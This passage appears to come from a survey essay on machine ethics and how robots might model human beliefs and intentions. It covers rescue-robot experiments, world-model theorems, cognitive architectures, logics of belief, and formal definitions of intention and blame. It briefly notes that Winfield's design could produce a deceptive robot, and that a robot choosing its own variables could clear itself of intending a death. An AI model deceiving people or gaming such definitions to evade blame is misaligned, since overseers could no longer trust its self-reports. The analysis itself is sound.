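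All three responses run into trouble in war. Briggs cites Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello's *Robotic Warfare* (2012) for the point that robots in peacekeeping or counter-insurgency would need to analyse people's intentions to tell combatants from civilians. In a battle between uniformed armies, a robot could often identify combatants by their uniforms, but insurgents don't usually wear them. A man digging beside a road at night may look the same whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a drain. Nobody has a reliable list of insurgents, asking the man is dangerous and may only get a lie, and a distant human supervisor may see no more than the robot does.

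The computer scientist Noel Sharkey told Scientific American that he could see "no way" for autonomous robots to make this distinction. Arkin (2014), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, is more hopeful that robots could reduce civilian deaths, and suggests they might follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do without all of a human's moral faculties. They could both be partly right. Some of the laws concern visible signs of intent, such as a surrendering soldier's white flag, and a robot could learn to recognise those, but the man with the spade gives no such sign. A robot could still obey a rule never to fire first, but it would then let him finish burying the bomb, which armies may not want.

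### Rescue without beliefs

Some rescues require a robot to predict what a person will do, but not to know what she thinks. Roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues Blum and Liu tested this idea with real machines in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). Their robot has a simulator that predicts how each of its possible actions would affect it and anyone nearby. Suppose the robot and a human are both approaching a hole, with the human on the robot's right. The simulator rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

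| The robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If all the robot's possible actions are equally safe for the human, it chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the one least dangerous for the human. Here it moves to the right, risking a low-speed collision, because the human will fall in if it doesn't.

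The team tested the design with small wheeled robots. One played the human, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Twice a second, the rescuer simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead. It assumed the other robot would continue in a straight line at the same speed. In every run, it left its own route, got in the other robot's way so that it turned aside, and then went on to its goal.

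The team then sent two robots towards the hole at once. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs: the rescuer saved one robot in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, although there was time to save at least one. In the failures, it started towards one robot and then switched to the other. It reassessed the situation every half-second and had no rule for sticking to a choice. The successes depended largely on small differences in timing that happened to favour one robot. Winfield's team could have added a tie-breaking rule but thought that ethicists should choose it. The rescuer probably needed a rule to finish one rescue before starting another, and knowing what the two endangered robots believed would hardly have helped.

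Winfield and his colleagues say the simulator gives the robot "a very simple artificial theory of mind". That is true only if predicting what others will do counts as having a theory of mind, which is the definition Winfield adopts in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018). He says there that his robots don't "know about minds", and that a robot may not need a theory of mind to behave ethically, though being able to predict intentions would probably let it help in more situations. He also reports that the same design can easily produce a deceptive robot.

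The experiments support the view that a machine can sometimes do the right thing without representing beliefs, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told the rescuing robot where the hole was, and an external tracking system supplied everyone's position. Predicting a straight path works for someone who hasn't noticed the hole, but it would lead the robot to wrongly block a repair worker who means to climb in.

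In some later experiments, the rescuer could call out "danger!" If the other robot answered "ok, understood", the rescuer changed its label for that robot from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it carry on. The label is close to the simplest possible model of a mind, since it represents only whether the other robot knows about the danger. Even so, it allows the rescuer to leave the repair worker alone. It also makes the rescuer depend on what people tell it, so it will let someone fall in if they say "understood" without having understood.

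### Must every capable agent contain a model?

Winfield's robot has a model of its surroundings because its builders gave it one. Two mathematical results seem to show that any sufficiently capable agent must have such a model, whatever its design. If they also showed that the model must include people's beliefs, they would answer this section's question.

The older result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room, and they claimed in their title that every good regulator of a system "must be a model of that system". According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*, the proof establishes much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state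 of the system in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed pattern of responses as a model. In this sense, a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it would be a model of the room, but so would a device that does the same thing in every state and has no information about the room.

Richens and his colleagues proved something stronger. "World model" is an ambiguous term, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, but their definition is exact. An environment has a finite number of states, and P is the probability that a given action in one state leads to a particular next state. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a limited error. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ measures how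 far it may fall short. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate each P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a 50% chance and an optimal agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps.

The proof recovers probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a door opens on some fraction of pushes, and a researcher offers the agent two ways to succeed over its next 100 pushes. It can switch on a green light and then get at most 50 openings, or switch on a red light and then get more than 50. A competent agent picks the colour with the better chance. The researcher then raises the threshold from 50. If the agent keeps choosing red until the threshold reaches 70 and then switches to green, the door must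 open on about 70% of pushes. The researcher has learned this without looking inside the agent, so the agent's behaviour must contain the information. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

Richens and his colleagues also proved that their theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can be perfect at one-step goals even if nobody can infer the probabilities from its choices. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think a lift door needs any model. A robot that looks after someone for a whole day is much closer to the kind of agent the theorem covers.

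But the theorem doesn't apply straightforwardly even to that robot. It assumes that the probabilities never change, whereas people learn, and that any state can eventually lead to any other, which rules out death and other permanent harm. It also assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of its world, and nobody can observe a belief. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last assumption and extends the result to agents that act partly at random, but the goals it considers still refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it can do as well as possible without knowing the hidden states. A robot with the goal that the patient swallows the pill may therefore never need to represent what she thinks. If its goal is instead that she *understands*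 what the pill is for, the person who chose that goal has already decided that her mind matters.

A good world model has to predict what the people in its environment will do, but it can do this without representing their beliefs and desires. For example, suppose Sally leaves her toy in a basket and Anne later moves it to a box. A household robot could predict that Sally will go to the basket by using the rule that people look for things where they last put them. The rule fails if Sally saw the move through a window. The robot's designers could add an exception for windows, then others for mirrors, phone calls and anything Anne might have told her. At some point it becomes simpler for the robot to keep one record of where Sally thinks the toy is and update it whenever she learns something.

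Engineers have a similar reason for modelling other agents explicitly. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a system trained only to predict what happens next treats changes caused by its partners as noise. The paper proposes adding a separate model of those partners so that the system can anticipate how they will respond. This is a good practical argument for mind models in machines that deal with many people in many situations, but it doesn't show that such machines are impossible without them, or that the model should resemble the way people understand each other.

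## Must machine ethics be built on a model of human thinking?

A care robot could keep a record of what its patients believe and want, and still reach its decisions by a method that no human has ever used. Bello and Bringsjord advise against designing it that way. In *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, they argue that machine ethicists should start from evidence about how people make moral judgements, and from computer models of the minds that make them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

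1. A machine that makes moral judgements needs concepts such as free will, person, moral agent and moral patient.
2. Philosophers have no widely accepted account of these concepts, and no agreement is in sight.
3. Designers therefore can't look up the correct account and program it. Nor should they expect a machine that always does the right thing by some general theory and can also explain itself to the people it works with.
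4. Ordinary people have their own versions of these concepts, which philosophers call *folk concepts*, and their moral intuitions draw on them.
5. Folk concepts may depend on how the human mind is organised, or its *cognitive architecture*.
6. Designers should therefore study folk concepts with computer models of that architecture, and not assume the perfectly rational agents found in much moral philosophy.

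Bello and Bringsjord call this solution tentative, and its first step doesn't hold for every machine. A triage robot that ranks patients by blood loss needs no view about free will. But suppose a resident called John has a spasm, his arm breaks a glass, and a care robot has to write the incident report. It could write "John broke a glass" or "a glass broke when John's arm jerked". To choose, it needs some idea of what counts as John's own action. The argument works best for machines that judge people or have to explain events to them.

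### Did John make the noise?

Bello and Bringsjord try out their approach on a puzzle about the self and causal responsibility, which is when people will say that a person caused something. Knobe and Nichols report experiments on these intuitions in *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*. In one story, John has a nerve disease, his arm twitches, and his hand pushes a glass off a table, making a loud noise. People in a New York park each rated one of two statements about the story from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). "John caused his arm to twitch" averaged 2.0, while "John caused the loud noise" averaged 4.8. It seems that John can cause a noise through a twitch that he didn't cause.

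Fear produced a similar pattern. When a bee landed next to John and his hand trembled, students were neutral on whether he caused his hand to move (3.95) but agreed that he caused the milk to spill (5.48). When he pulled his hand away instead, they agreed with both statements.

Knobe and Nichols conclude that people have no fixed view of where the self ends. When people concentrate on a single movement, they treat John's nerves and fears as part of the situation he has to cope with, but when they think about the whole scene, including the table and the broken glass, they count his nerves and fears as part of him.

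Bello and Bringsjord suspect that much of the variation in answers to their own case comes from people's mindreading combined with the way the mind organises concepts. For the latter they use Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's theory of *psychological distance*, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are less likely or further from them in time, space or social relationship. For example, people think of a holiday next year as a rest, but of a holiday tomorrow in terms of packing and passports. Bello and Bringsjord added constraints based on this theory to an existing computer model of mindreading. The theory suits cases like John's because people thinking abstractly see him as a single object that knocks things over, while people thinking concretely distinguish his hand, his fear and the person who has to deal with both.

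The experiments also pose a problem for the argument. Knobe and Nichols asked people to imagine a universe in which earlier events completely cause every decision. Only 14% said anyone there could be fully morally responsible. But when the question was about a man in that universe who burns his wife and children to death, 72% said he was fully responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility is possible in such a universe, and the folk concept supports either answer, depending on the question. Programming the folk concept into a machine would therefore not settle the disagreement.

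The same result supports the part of the argument about cognitive architecture. A robot couldn't predict which answer people will give from a list of folk concepts. It would need some model of why a vividly described murder changes their minds.

### A program that imagines being Sue

Bello and Bringsjord extended a mindreading model that Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis presented in 2007 in *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs*. The model is built in Polyscheme, a cognitive architecture that combines several kinds of reasoning by making them all attend to the same thing at the same time. The model's task is a version of the Sally and Anne story. Sue sees a cookie in jar A and goes outside, and the cookie moves to jar B while she is away. The model has to work out where Sue thinks the cookie is.

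Once the program recognises Sue as an agent, it creates an imaginary world in which it *is* Sue. It copies its own beliefs into that world but marks them as slightly less certain, so that conflicting information there can override them. It also has a few everyday rules, for example that someone who can see an object knows where it is, and that objects tend to stay where they are.

At this point the program makes the typical three-year-old's mistake. It has seen the cookie move to jar B, so it copies that fact into the imaginary world and concludes that Sue also thinks the cookie is there. To get the right answer, it has to notice that it can see jar B and Sue can't. It then shifts its attention to what Sue saw, and works out again that the cookie should still be in jar A. The program learns to make this shift because its predictions tend to fail when people can see different things. Bello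 and colleagues infer that three-year-olds already know everything they need to pass the test and only have to learn where to direct their attention.

*Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation* (Bello and Guarini, 2010) turned this into a general procedure. The program simulates being the other person, looks for differences between that person and itself, overrides its own beliefs wherever it finds one, and then predicts what the person will do. It can examine its own current beliefs the same way, by simulating itself. In that case it has no differences to override, which might explain why people find it easier to report their own thoughts than to guess someone else's.

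The model shows that this mechanism could produce both the three-year-old's answer and the four-year-old's, but not that children use it. Bello and colleagues describe a rival program by Noah Goodman and others that starts with two theories, one in which people know whatever is true and one in which they know only what they have seen. The program favors the first because it is simpler, then switches to the second after enough unexpected results. It goes through the same two stages without simulating being someone else. A psychologist would want to know which program is closer to a real child, but a robot that only has to tell Sue where her cookie went could use either.

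### Theory, simulation or interaction

Goodman's program follows the theory account of mindreading, in which people apply a body of knowledge about minds. The Polyscheme model is closer to the simulation account, in which people use their own minds as a model. The difference matters a good deal for a machine that doesn't work like a human.

On the theory account, the difference between machine and human is no obstacle in principle. A robot that has never been thirsty can store the fact that thirsty people look for water. But it would have to store a great deal. People differ in how they reason as well as in what they believe, so Bello and colleagues ask whether the robot would need a separate theory of how each person draws conclusions. Bello and Guarini add that defenders of the account have never explained how anyone could search so large a theory quickly enough, which is the frame problem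 again.

Simulation saves most of this storage. To predict what Sue will conclude from what she saw, the mindreader draws the conclusion itself. But this works only as far as the two minds are alike. A robot that never gets tired would predict that a nurse will be as careful in the twelfth hour of her shift as in the first. Someone would have to give it an override for tiredness, then others for embarrassment, grief and pain. Each override is a piece of theory, so a machine will need more theory the less it resembles the people around it. Even the Polyscheme model needs a rule about what people can see, and Bello and colleagues acknowledge that it mixes simulation with explicit rules.

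The philosopher Shaun Gallagher thinks both accounts exaggerate how often people need to work out what is in someone else's mind. On his view, we usually see that a person is angry or is reaching for the salt, and we respond, without inferring anything hidden. We learn to do this as babies, by exchanging facial expressions, sounds and gestures with other people. We theorise or simulate occasionally, when someone's behaviour puzzles us. Gallagher also objects that the false-belief task makes the child watch a scene from outside, whereas most of our understanding of other people comes from interacting with them.

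If Gallagher is right, the designers of a care robot should worry less about its database of beliefs and more about its timing, its gaze and whether it stops when a patient stiffens. A machine with an unfamiliar body might do badly at this however well it reasoned. But a robot that responds only to what it perceives can't help Sally while she is out of the room, and her false belief won't show on her face until she opens the basket. For cases like hers, the robot still needs a theory or a simulation.

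### The robot that uses itself as a model

*An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes a robot based on simulation. The robot, Leonardo, has a face and arms and uses the same systems to run its own behaviour and to interpret people's behaviour.

To work out what someone believes, the robot Leonardo converts its sensor data to that person's point of view, removes whatever the person can't see, and feeds the rest into a second copy of its own belief system. If the person leaves the room, this copy stops updating and keeps an out-of-date record of what the person believes, so Leonardo needs no separate mechanism for false beliefs.

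To work out what someone wants, Leonardo matches the person's movements to movements it can make itself. Because human bodies are shaped differently from the robot's, people first have to copy its poses so it can learn how their positions correspond to its own. It then uses its knowledge of tasks to infer the person's goal from their actions. Suppose a man saw cookies go into box A, and someone moved them to box B while he was out. When he comes back and reaches for the lock on box A, Leonardo reasons from the lock to the box, and from the box to what he believes is in it, and concludes that he wants cookies. It then uses its own belief that the cookies are in box B, and can open that box or give him an identical packet.

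The design does make the machine use itself as the model, but it depends on similarities to people that its builders gave it. Leonardo can recognise a reach because it can reach, and it can infer that someone wants cookies because "get cookies" is one of its own tasks. It has never been hungry and doesn't need to be to make this inference. But it has nothing in its own workings from which to infer that the man is diabetic and ashamed of wanting cookies, or that he would rather find them himself.

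Breazeal and colleagues also gave the problem of the swapped boxes to 20 adults, who could help a partner by handing over a packet. Fourteen chose the right packet and three the wrong one. Several participants said they had trouble remembering where things were and who believed what. A program can avoid this problem by keeping a list, so a robot that imitated human mindreading, including the limits of human memory, would be worse at helping.

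### One mechanism for every decision

Bello and Bringsjord model particular concepts, while Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, propose using a model of the whole mind. Their architecture, LIDA, follows Bernard Baars's *global workspace theory*, according to which many unconscious processes compete for attention and the winner broadcasts its information to all the others. LIDA repeats a short cycle in which it takes in its situation, selects the most pressing part, broadcasts that part and chooses an action. They estimate that humans go through this cycle five to ten times a second.

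Values enter LIDA as feelings, each with a positive or negative strength that makes some actions more likely and others less. Harder decisions take many cycles and follow the psychologist William James's account of decision-making. In a care robot, one process might propose waking a patient for her pill, another might object because she slept badly, and a third might support the proposal because the dose is overdue. A proposal starts a timer, an objection stops it, and the robot acts if the timer runs out. The timer gets slightly shorter with each restart, so a proposal is more likely to succeed the longer the robot deliberates. This mechanism might have helped Winfield's rescuing robot, which switched between two endangered robots and saved neither.

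Wallach and colleagues want to show that many moral decisions need no special moral faculty, only the machinery used for any decision. They don't claim that a moral machine must work as humans do. They copy humans because human cognition was the only model they had of general intelligence or moral decision-making. That reason is weaker now, because the most capable AI systems learned from enormous amounts of human writing and aren't built on a psychologist's model of the mind.

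LIDA's moral abilities are also untested. Its predecessor found new postings for US sailors, but Wallach and colleagues had implemented only parts of LIDA, and they accepted that nobody could judge its moral competence until it was built. In Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Wallach later said that the first serious effort to build a machine that makes moral judgements was Delphi, a program that learned from people's verdicts on everyday situations.

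### What ethics could learn from vision

In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues hope to do for moral judgement what the neuroscientist David Marr did for vision. Marr set out to describe vision precisely enough to program it. He treated seeing as a process that turns one kind of information into another, such as patterns of light into a description of objects. Awad and colleagues think this approach helped engineers build machines that see and helped psychologists understand how people see.

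One of their examples is the thought "what if everyone did that?" As a procedure, it has three steps: estimate how many people would like to do the same thing, work out what would happen if they all did, and judge from the result how acceptable the action is. A machine could apply this to a situation that no rulebook covers.

They don't expect human judgements to be right as they stand, so they propose a computational version of *reflective equilibrium*, a method in which philosophers compare general principles with judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less defensible. Suppose a program follows the plausible principle of giving donated kidneys to the patients in the best general health, but tests show that this puts poor patients at a disadvantage because they tend to have more illnesses. The designers then change the principle and test it again. Sometimes the public's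 judgement conflicts with a principle. A German commission ruled that self-driving cars must not take victims' ages into account, but surveys show that people generally want to spare the young.

The comparison with vision has a weakness. When a program and a person disagree about whether there is a stop sign ahead, someone can go and look, but nobody can check that way whether age should count. Marr also distinguished the problem a visual system solves from the procedure it uses to solve it, and a camera with suitable software can solve the same problem by a different procedure. By analogy, a machine might use a different procedure from humans to address the problems that human morality deals with.

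### Copying the faults

In *Ethics for Robots* (2018), Leben argues that human moral psychology evolved to help self-interested creatures cooperate. He thinks engineers should work on the problem of cooperation directly, taking lessons from our psychology where they are useful. His own solution, drawn from John Rawls, is to choose the option under which the worst-off person does best.

Leben's approach is attractive mainly because it doesn't deliberately build in human faults. People excuse their political allies too easily and change their minds when the wording changes. Some of their shortcuts make sense only for a creature with a poor memory and little time, and there seems to be no reason to build these into a machine with neither limitation.

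Awad and colleagues reply that designers can describe human judgement first and correct it afterwards. For kidney allocation, researchers ask the public which features of a patient should count, and people name urgency but not race. The researchers then use people's choices between pairs of patients to estimate how much weight each accepted feature gets, and adjust the result towards what unbiased people would choose. This seems workable, but it gives up part of the case for copying humans, because whoever makes the corrections needs a standard for what counts as a bias, and that standard can't just be what people think.

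A better argument for staying close to human thinking is that people have to understand the machine's reasons. If a robot refuses to wake a patient and its only explanation is a page of numbers, the nurse can't tell whether it has made a mistake.

But an explanation can be easy to follow even if the method behind it isn't human. Leben's rule yields a short one: "any other choice would have left somebody worse off than this." The machine does need a model of its listener, though. John's daughter may read "John broke a glass" as blaming him, and a robot that can predict this can mention his spasm. It can do this without sharing her concept of the self, just as a doctor can explain an injection to a child without thinking like one.

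A humanlike design also doesn't guarantee accurate explanations. In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, then said they had chosen it for its quality. Bello and Guarini suggest that their architecture might account for errors like this, since it can inspect its beliefs but not the processes that produced them. A robot built this way might give the nurse a clear, familiar but false reason for letting the patient sleep, while a less humanlike robot could give her the true reason if it logged which facts changed its decision.

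## How can beliefs and intentions be represented in a computer?

A household robot could store Sally's mistake as a line of text, "Sally believes that the toy is in the basket". It would also need rules that let it infer from this line that Sally will probably go to the basket, but not that the toy is there. Researchers have proposed several formats for storing mental states, which differ mainly in these rules.

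### Belief as a set of possible worlds

The standard logic of belief goes back to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A person believes a statement if it is true in every world compatible with her beliefs:

B_a p is true in world w if and only if p is true in every world compatible with what a believes in w.

Three worlds are enough for a version of the story in which Sally secretly watches Anne through a window.

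| World | What happens | Where the toy is | Compatible with Sally's beliefs | Compatible with Anne's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anne leaves the toy alone | Basket | World 1 | World 1 |
| 2 | Anne moves the toy and Sally sees nothing | Box | World 1 | World 2 |
| 3 | Anne moves the toy and Sally secretly watches | Box | World 3 | World 2 |

In world 3, Sally correctly believes that the toy is in the box. To find out what Anne thinks Sally believes, we start at world 3 and move to world 2, the only world compatible with Anne's beliefs. From there we move to world 1, the only world compatible with Sally's beliefs in world 2. The toy is in the basket in world 1, so Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket (B_Anne B_Sally basket). One more step shows that Sally knows Anne thinks this. A robot with this table could work out why Sally is pretending to search the basket.

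The same definition makes everyone a perfect reasoner. If p logically implies q, then q is true in every possible world where p is true, so anyone who believes p also believes q. Everyone would therefore believe every theorem of mathematics. Logicians call this the problem of *logical omniscience*.

It matters for moral judgement because people often do harm through bad reasoning. Suppose a nurse knows that a patient weighs 62 kilos and should get 0.15 milligrams of a drug per kilo. The right dose is 9.3 milligrams, but he misplaces the decimal point and gives 93. A robot using this logic could suppose that he misread the chart or the syringe, but not that he got the calculation wrong. If it knows that he read both correctly, it has to conclude that he deliberately gave ten times the right dose.

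*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes one remedy, which is to add impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail. Each impossible world is a set of sentences, which could include the false sentence "62 × 0.15 = 93". But if any set is allowed, having one belief no longer implies having another. Even if the robot knows Sally thinks the toy is in the basket, it can't infer that she thinks it isn't in the box. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats the problem as balancing idealisation against the agent's actual logical abilities. The right balance is probably different for a pharmacist than for a nurse at the end of a night shift.

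### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Sally's beliefs alone don't determine what she will do, since she might not want the toy. Programs with a *belief-desire-intention* architecture therefore store three things: beliefs (what the program treats as true), desires (goals it may pursue) and intentions (plans it has committed to). The separate store for intentions comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions are more than strong desires because they commit people to plans.

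In a typical cycle, the program updates its beliefs, picks a goal it could achieve, commits to a plan and carries out the next step. It usually reconsiders only when the plan has succeeded, failed or become pointless. Winfield's indecisive rescue robot lacked this kind of commitment.

The three stores describe the program's own states, so the robot needs another set under Sally's name to represent hers, much as Leonardo kept a copy of its belief system for each person. It also needs a definition of intention that leaves out side effects, and possible worlds don't easily provide one. Suppose we say that a doctor intends whatever is true in all the worlds he is aiming for. If the morphine he gives is certain to shorten the patient's life, all those worlds include the earlier death. A doctor who only wants to relieve pain would then count as intending to kill.

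### Automating the doctrine of double effect

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a logic called the *deontic cognitive event calculus* ("deontic" means concerned with obligation). It represents each mental state with an operator that takes an agent, a time and a statement. For example, B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at time t. Similar operators represent knowledge (K), desire (D), intention (I) and perception (P), and another, O, represents what an agent ought to do in a given situation. An older logic, the event calculus, keeps track of which conditions hold at which times and which actions start or end them.

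Ordinary logic lets us swap two names for the same thing, but the operators block this swap in statements about what someone knows. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, and the owner is in fact Moe. If we could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", we could prove that the detective knows Moe is the killer, even if she has no idea who owns the knife.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds and define each operator by its rules of proof. Under one rule, a hearer who is told something comes to believe that the speaker believes it. The hearer doesn't have to believe it, so a robot with this rule needn't be as gullible as Briggs's GI-1. But another rule lets agents believe anything that follows from their beliefs, so the nurse's arithmetic mistake is still impossible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that ordinary people don't reason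 this well, and think the rule fits organisations and strategic actors better.

They then state the doctrine of double effect as conditions on an action α by agent a at time t in situation σ. Γ is everything the system has been told, ⊢ means "proves", and ⊬ means "does not prove". The number μ(f, y) is the value of condition f at time y.

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The action is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
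| The net benefit is greater than a set amount γ | Γ ⊢ Σ_y (Σ μ(f, y) for each f that α starts − Σ μ(f, y) for each f that α ends) > γ |
| The agent intends at least one good effect | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some good effect g |
| The agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every bad effect b |
| No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for every b and g |
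| The agent would rather not have to do it | Not yet formalised |

(The paper's first formula has an extra ¬ before the O, apparently by mistake, since it would let forbidden actions pass.) The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to". To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes every statement that mentions anything involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer happens, the bad effect was a means to it.

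Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two *trolley problems*, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people on a track. In one, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push someone in front of it, which will stop it and kill that person. If we delete the person on the side track, switching still saves the two, so that death is a side effect. If we delete the person the agent pushes, nothing stops the trolley, so that death is a means of saving them. The program approved the switch and rejected the push, which failed only the condition about means. Each description contained about 40 statements, and no stage took much more than a second.

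The program's task was easy, however, because its designers had specified that it ought to save the two people, and a rule turned this obligation into an intention. Nothing in the description could have produced an intention to kill. A system whose intentions nobody wrote down is a harder case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person, but one has learned to like killing dogs. The cars move in the same way, but only one complies with the doctrine. An inspector who can't see inside the cars could ask them what they intended, but would have to trust their answers.

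Another weakness is that two of the conditions require that something can't be proved. No procedure can always establish this in a logic this expressive, so in practice a robot would have to stop searching for a proof at some point and assume none exists. It might then miss a bad intention because it ran out of time. The 2017 version also can't represent uncertainty. *Strength Factors* (2017) adds a way to do so to this family of logics, and Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, sketch better ways to automate the proofs.

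### Would he still have done it?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that we can't infer someone's intentions from their values alone. Most people would love to win a million dollars, but they don't intend to, because they know they almost certainly won't. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) derive intentions from both values and beliefs about what an action will cause. They propose that someone intends a result if they would have acted differently had the action not caused it.

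They use *influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect a person's decisions to events and the events to their value for that person. The person follows the policy σ* with the highest expected utility, which is the value U of each possible outcome ζ weighted by its probability:

σ* = the policy σ that maximises Σ_ζ P(ζ | σ) U(ζ)

An intention is then a smallest set of foreseen results whose removal from the diagram would change σ*.

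Suppose Hank can divert a trolley from five people to a side track with one person on it. He values saving the five at 5, the one death at −1, and the effort of throwing the switch at −0.1. Throwing the switch is worth 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9, and doing nothing is worth 0, so he throws it. Without the death, throwing the switch would be worth 4.9 and he would still do it, so the death is a side effect. Without the five lives saved, throwing the switch would be worth −1.1 and he wouldn't do it, so he intends to save the five.

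The definition also covers plans with several steps. If Hank diverts the trolley from one person towards five, he seems to be doing something terrible, unless he means to throw a second switch that will send it down an empty track. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to find throwing the first switch permissible if they think he intends to throw the second.

To predict how many people will find an action permissible, they combine the probability h that the person intended harm with the number d of lives saved minus lives lost:

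permissibility = 0.8 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − h))) + 0.2 / (1 + e^(−0.3d))

For five lives against one, d is 4. The formula gives 0.80 if people think there is a 10% chance that Hank wanted to harm someone, and 0.24 if they think the chance is 60%.

The team asked 100 people online about 11 versions of the side-track story, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. People were more willing to accept throwing the switch when it saved more people and killed fewer. They were most likely to think Hank meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when the victim was his brother. The model's predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.97, or at 0.95 in a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five.

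This is an impressive fit, but all 11 stories had the same track layout, in which killing the person on the side track is never a means to saving anyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people infer what Hank wants than of whether they separate means from side effects as the model does. For evidence of the latter, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on earlier findings that people find throwing the switch less acceptable on the *loop track*, where the side track rejoins the main one and the trolley will kill the five unless it hits the man on the loop.

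Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, refine the test. They don't remove a result but hold it fixed. Someone who does a intends to affect a set of results O if O is a smallest set for which

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O as it would be if he did a)

for some relevant alternative a′. In other words, once the results in O are guaranteed, he has no more reason to do a. The table applies this to Hank, for whom throwing the switch is worth 3.9 on either track.

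| Track | Result held fixed | Value of doing nothing | Does Hank intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | The five survive | 5 | Yes |
| Side track | The man dies | −1 | No |
| Loop track | The trolley hits the man | 5 − 1 = 4 | Yes |
| Loop track | The man dies | −1 | No |

So on the loop track, Hank intends the trolley to hit the man but doesn't intend him to die. This depends on treating the collision and the death as separate events. If the programmer uses one variable for both, holding the death fixed also stops the trolley. Doing nothing is then worth 4, and Hank intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of variables, and suggest using one variable if Hank can't imagine the man surviving. But a robot that chose its own variables could clear itself of intending a death by using separate variables for the death and the collision that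 causes it.

They add that a person intends only the result he likes best among those he thinks possible. So a surgeon who performs a risky cancer operation intends to cure the patient, even if the patient dies. When success is very unlikely, as with a lottery ticket, they think "hopes" is a better word than "intends".

### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention. The first step is to calculate how much more likely the action a made a bad outcome φ than an alternative a′ would have:

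δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost the person more:

blame = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the cost of an action to the person, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. A smaller N makes cost a better excuse. The person's blame for the outcome is the highest figure for any alternative.

Suppose a nurse gives an injection without checking the label, which makes the chance of harm 30% instead of 5%. Checking would have taken 2 units of effort, and N is 10. Her blame is 0.25 × 8/10 = 0.2. If checking had meant leaving another patient in danger, a drawback rated at 9 instead of 2, her blame would be only 0.025.

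The results are odder for Hank. If he throws the switch, his blame for the one death is 1, the maximum, although he didn't intend it. If he does nothing, his blame for the five deaths is 0.99 (with N set to 10 and the cost of throwing the switch set to 0.1). The formula assigns blame for one outcome at a time, so it can't determine what a robot in Hank's position should do.

It also leaves a moral question to whoever supplies the probabilities. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug may sincerely think it is safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say we should use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. This seems right, and it fits the finding that people blame Grace a little for an unjustified belief about the powder. But someone still has to decide how much a doctor ought to read.

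### How little would do?

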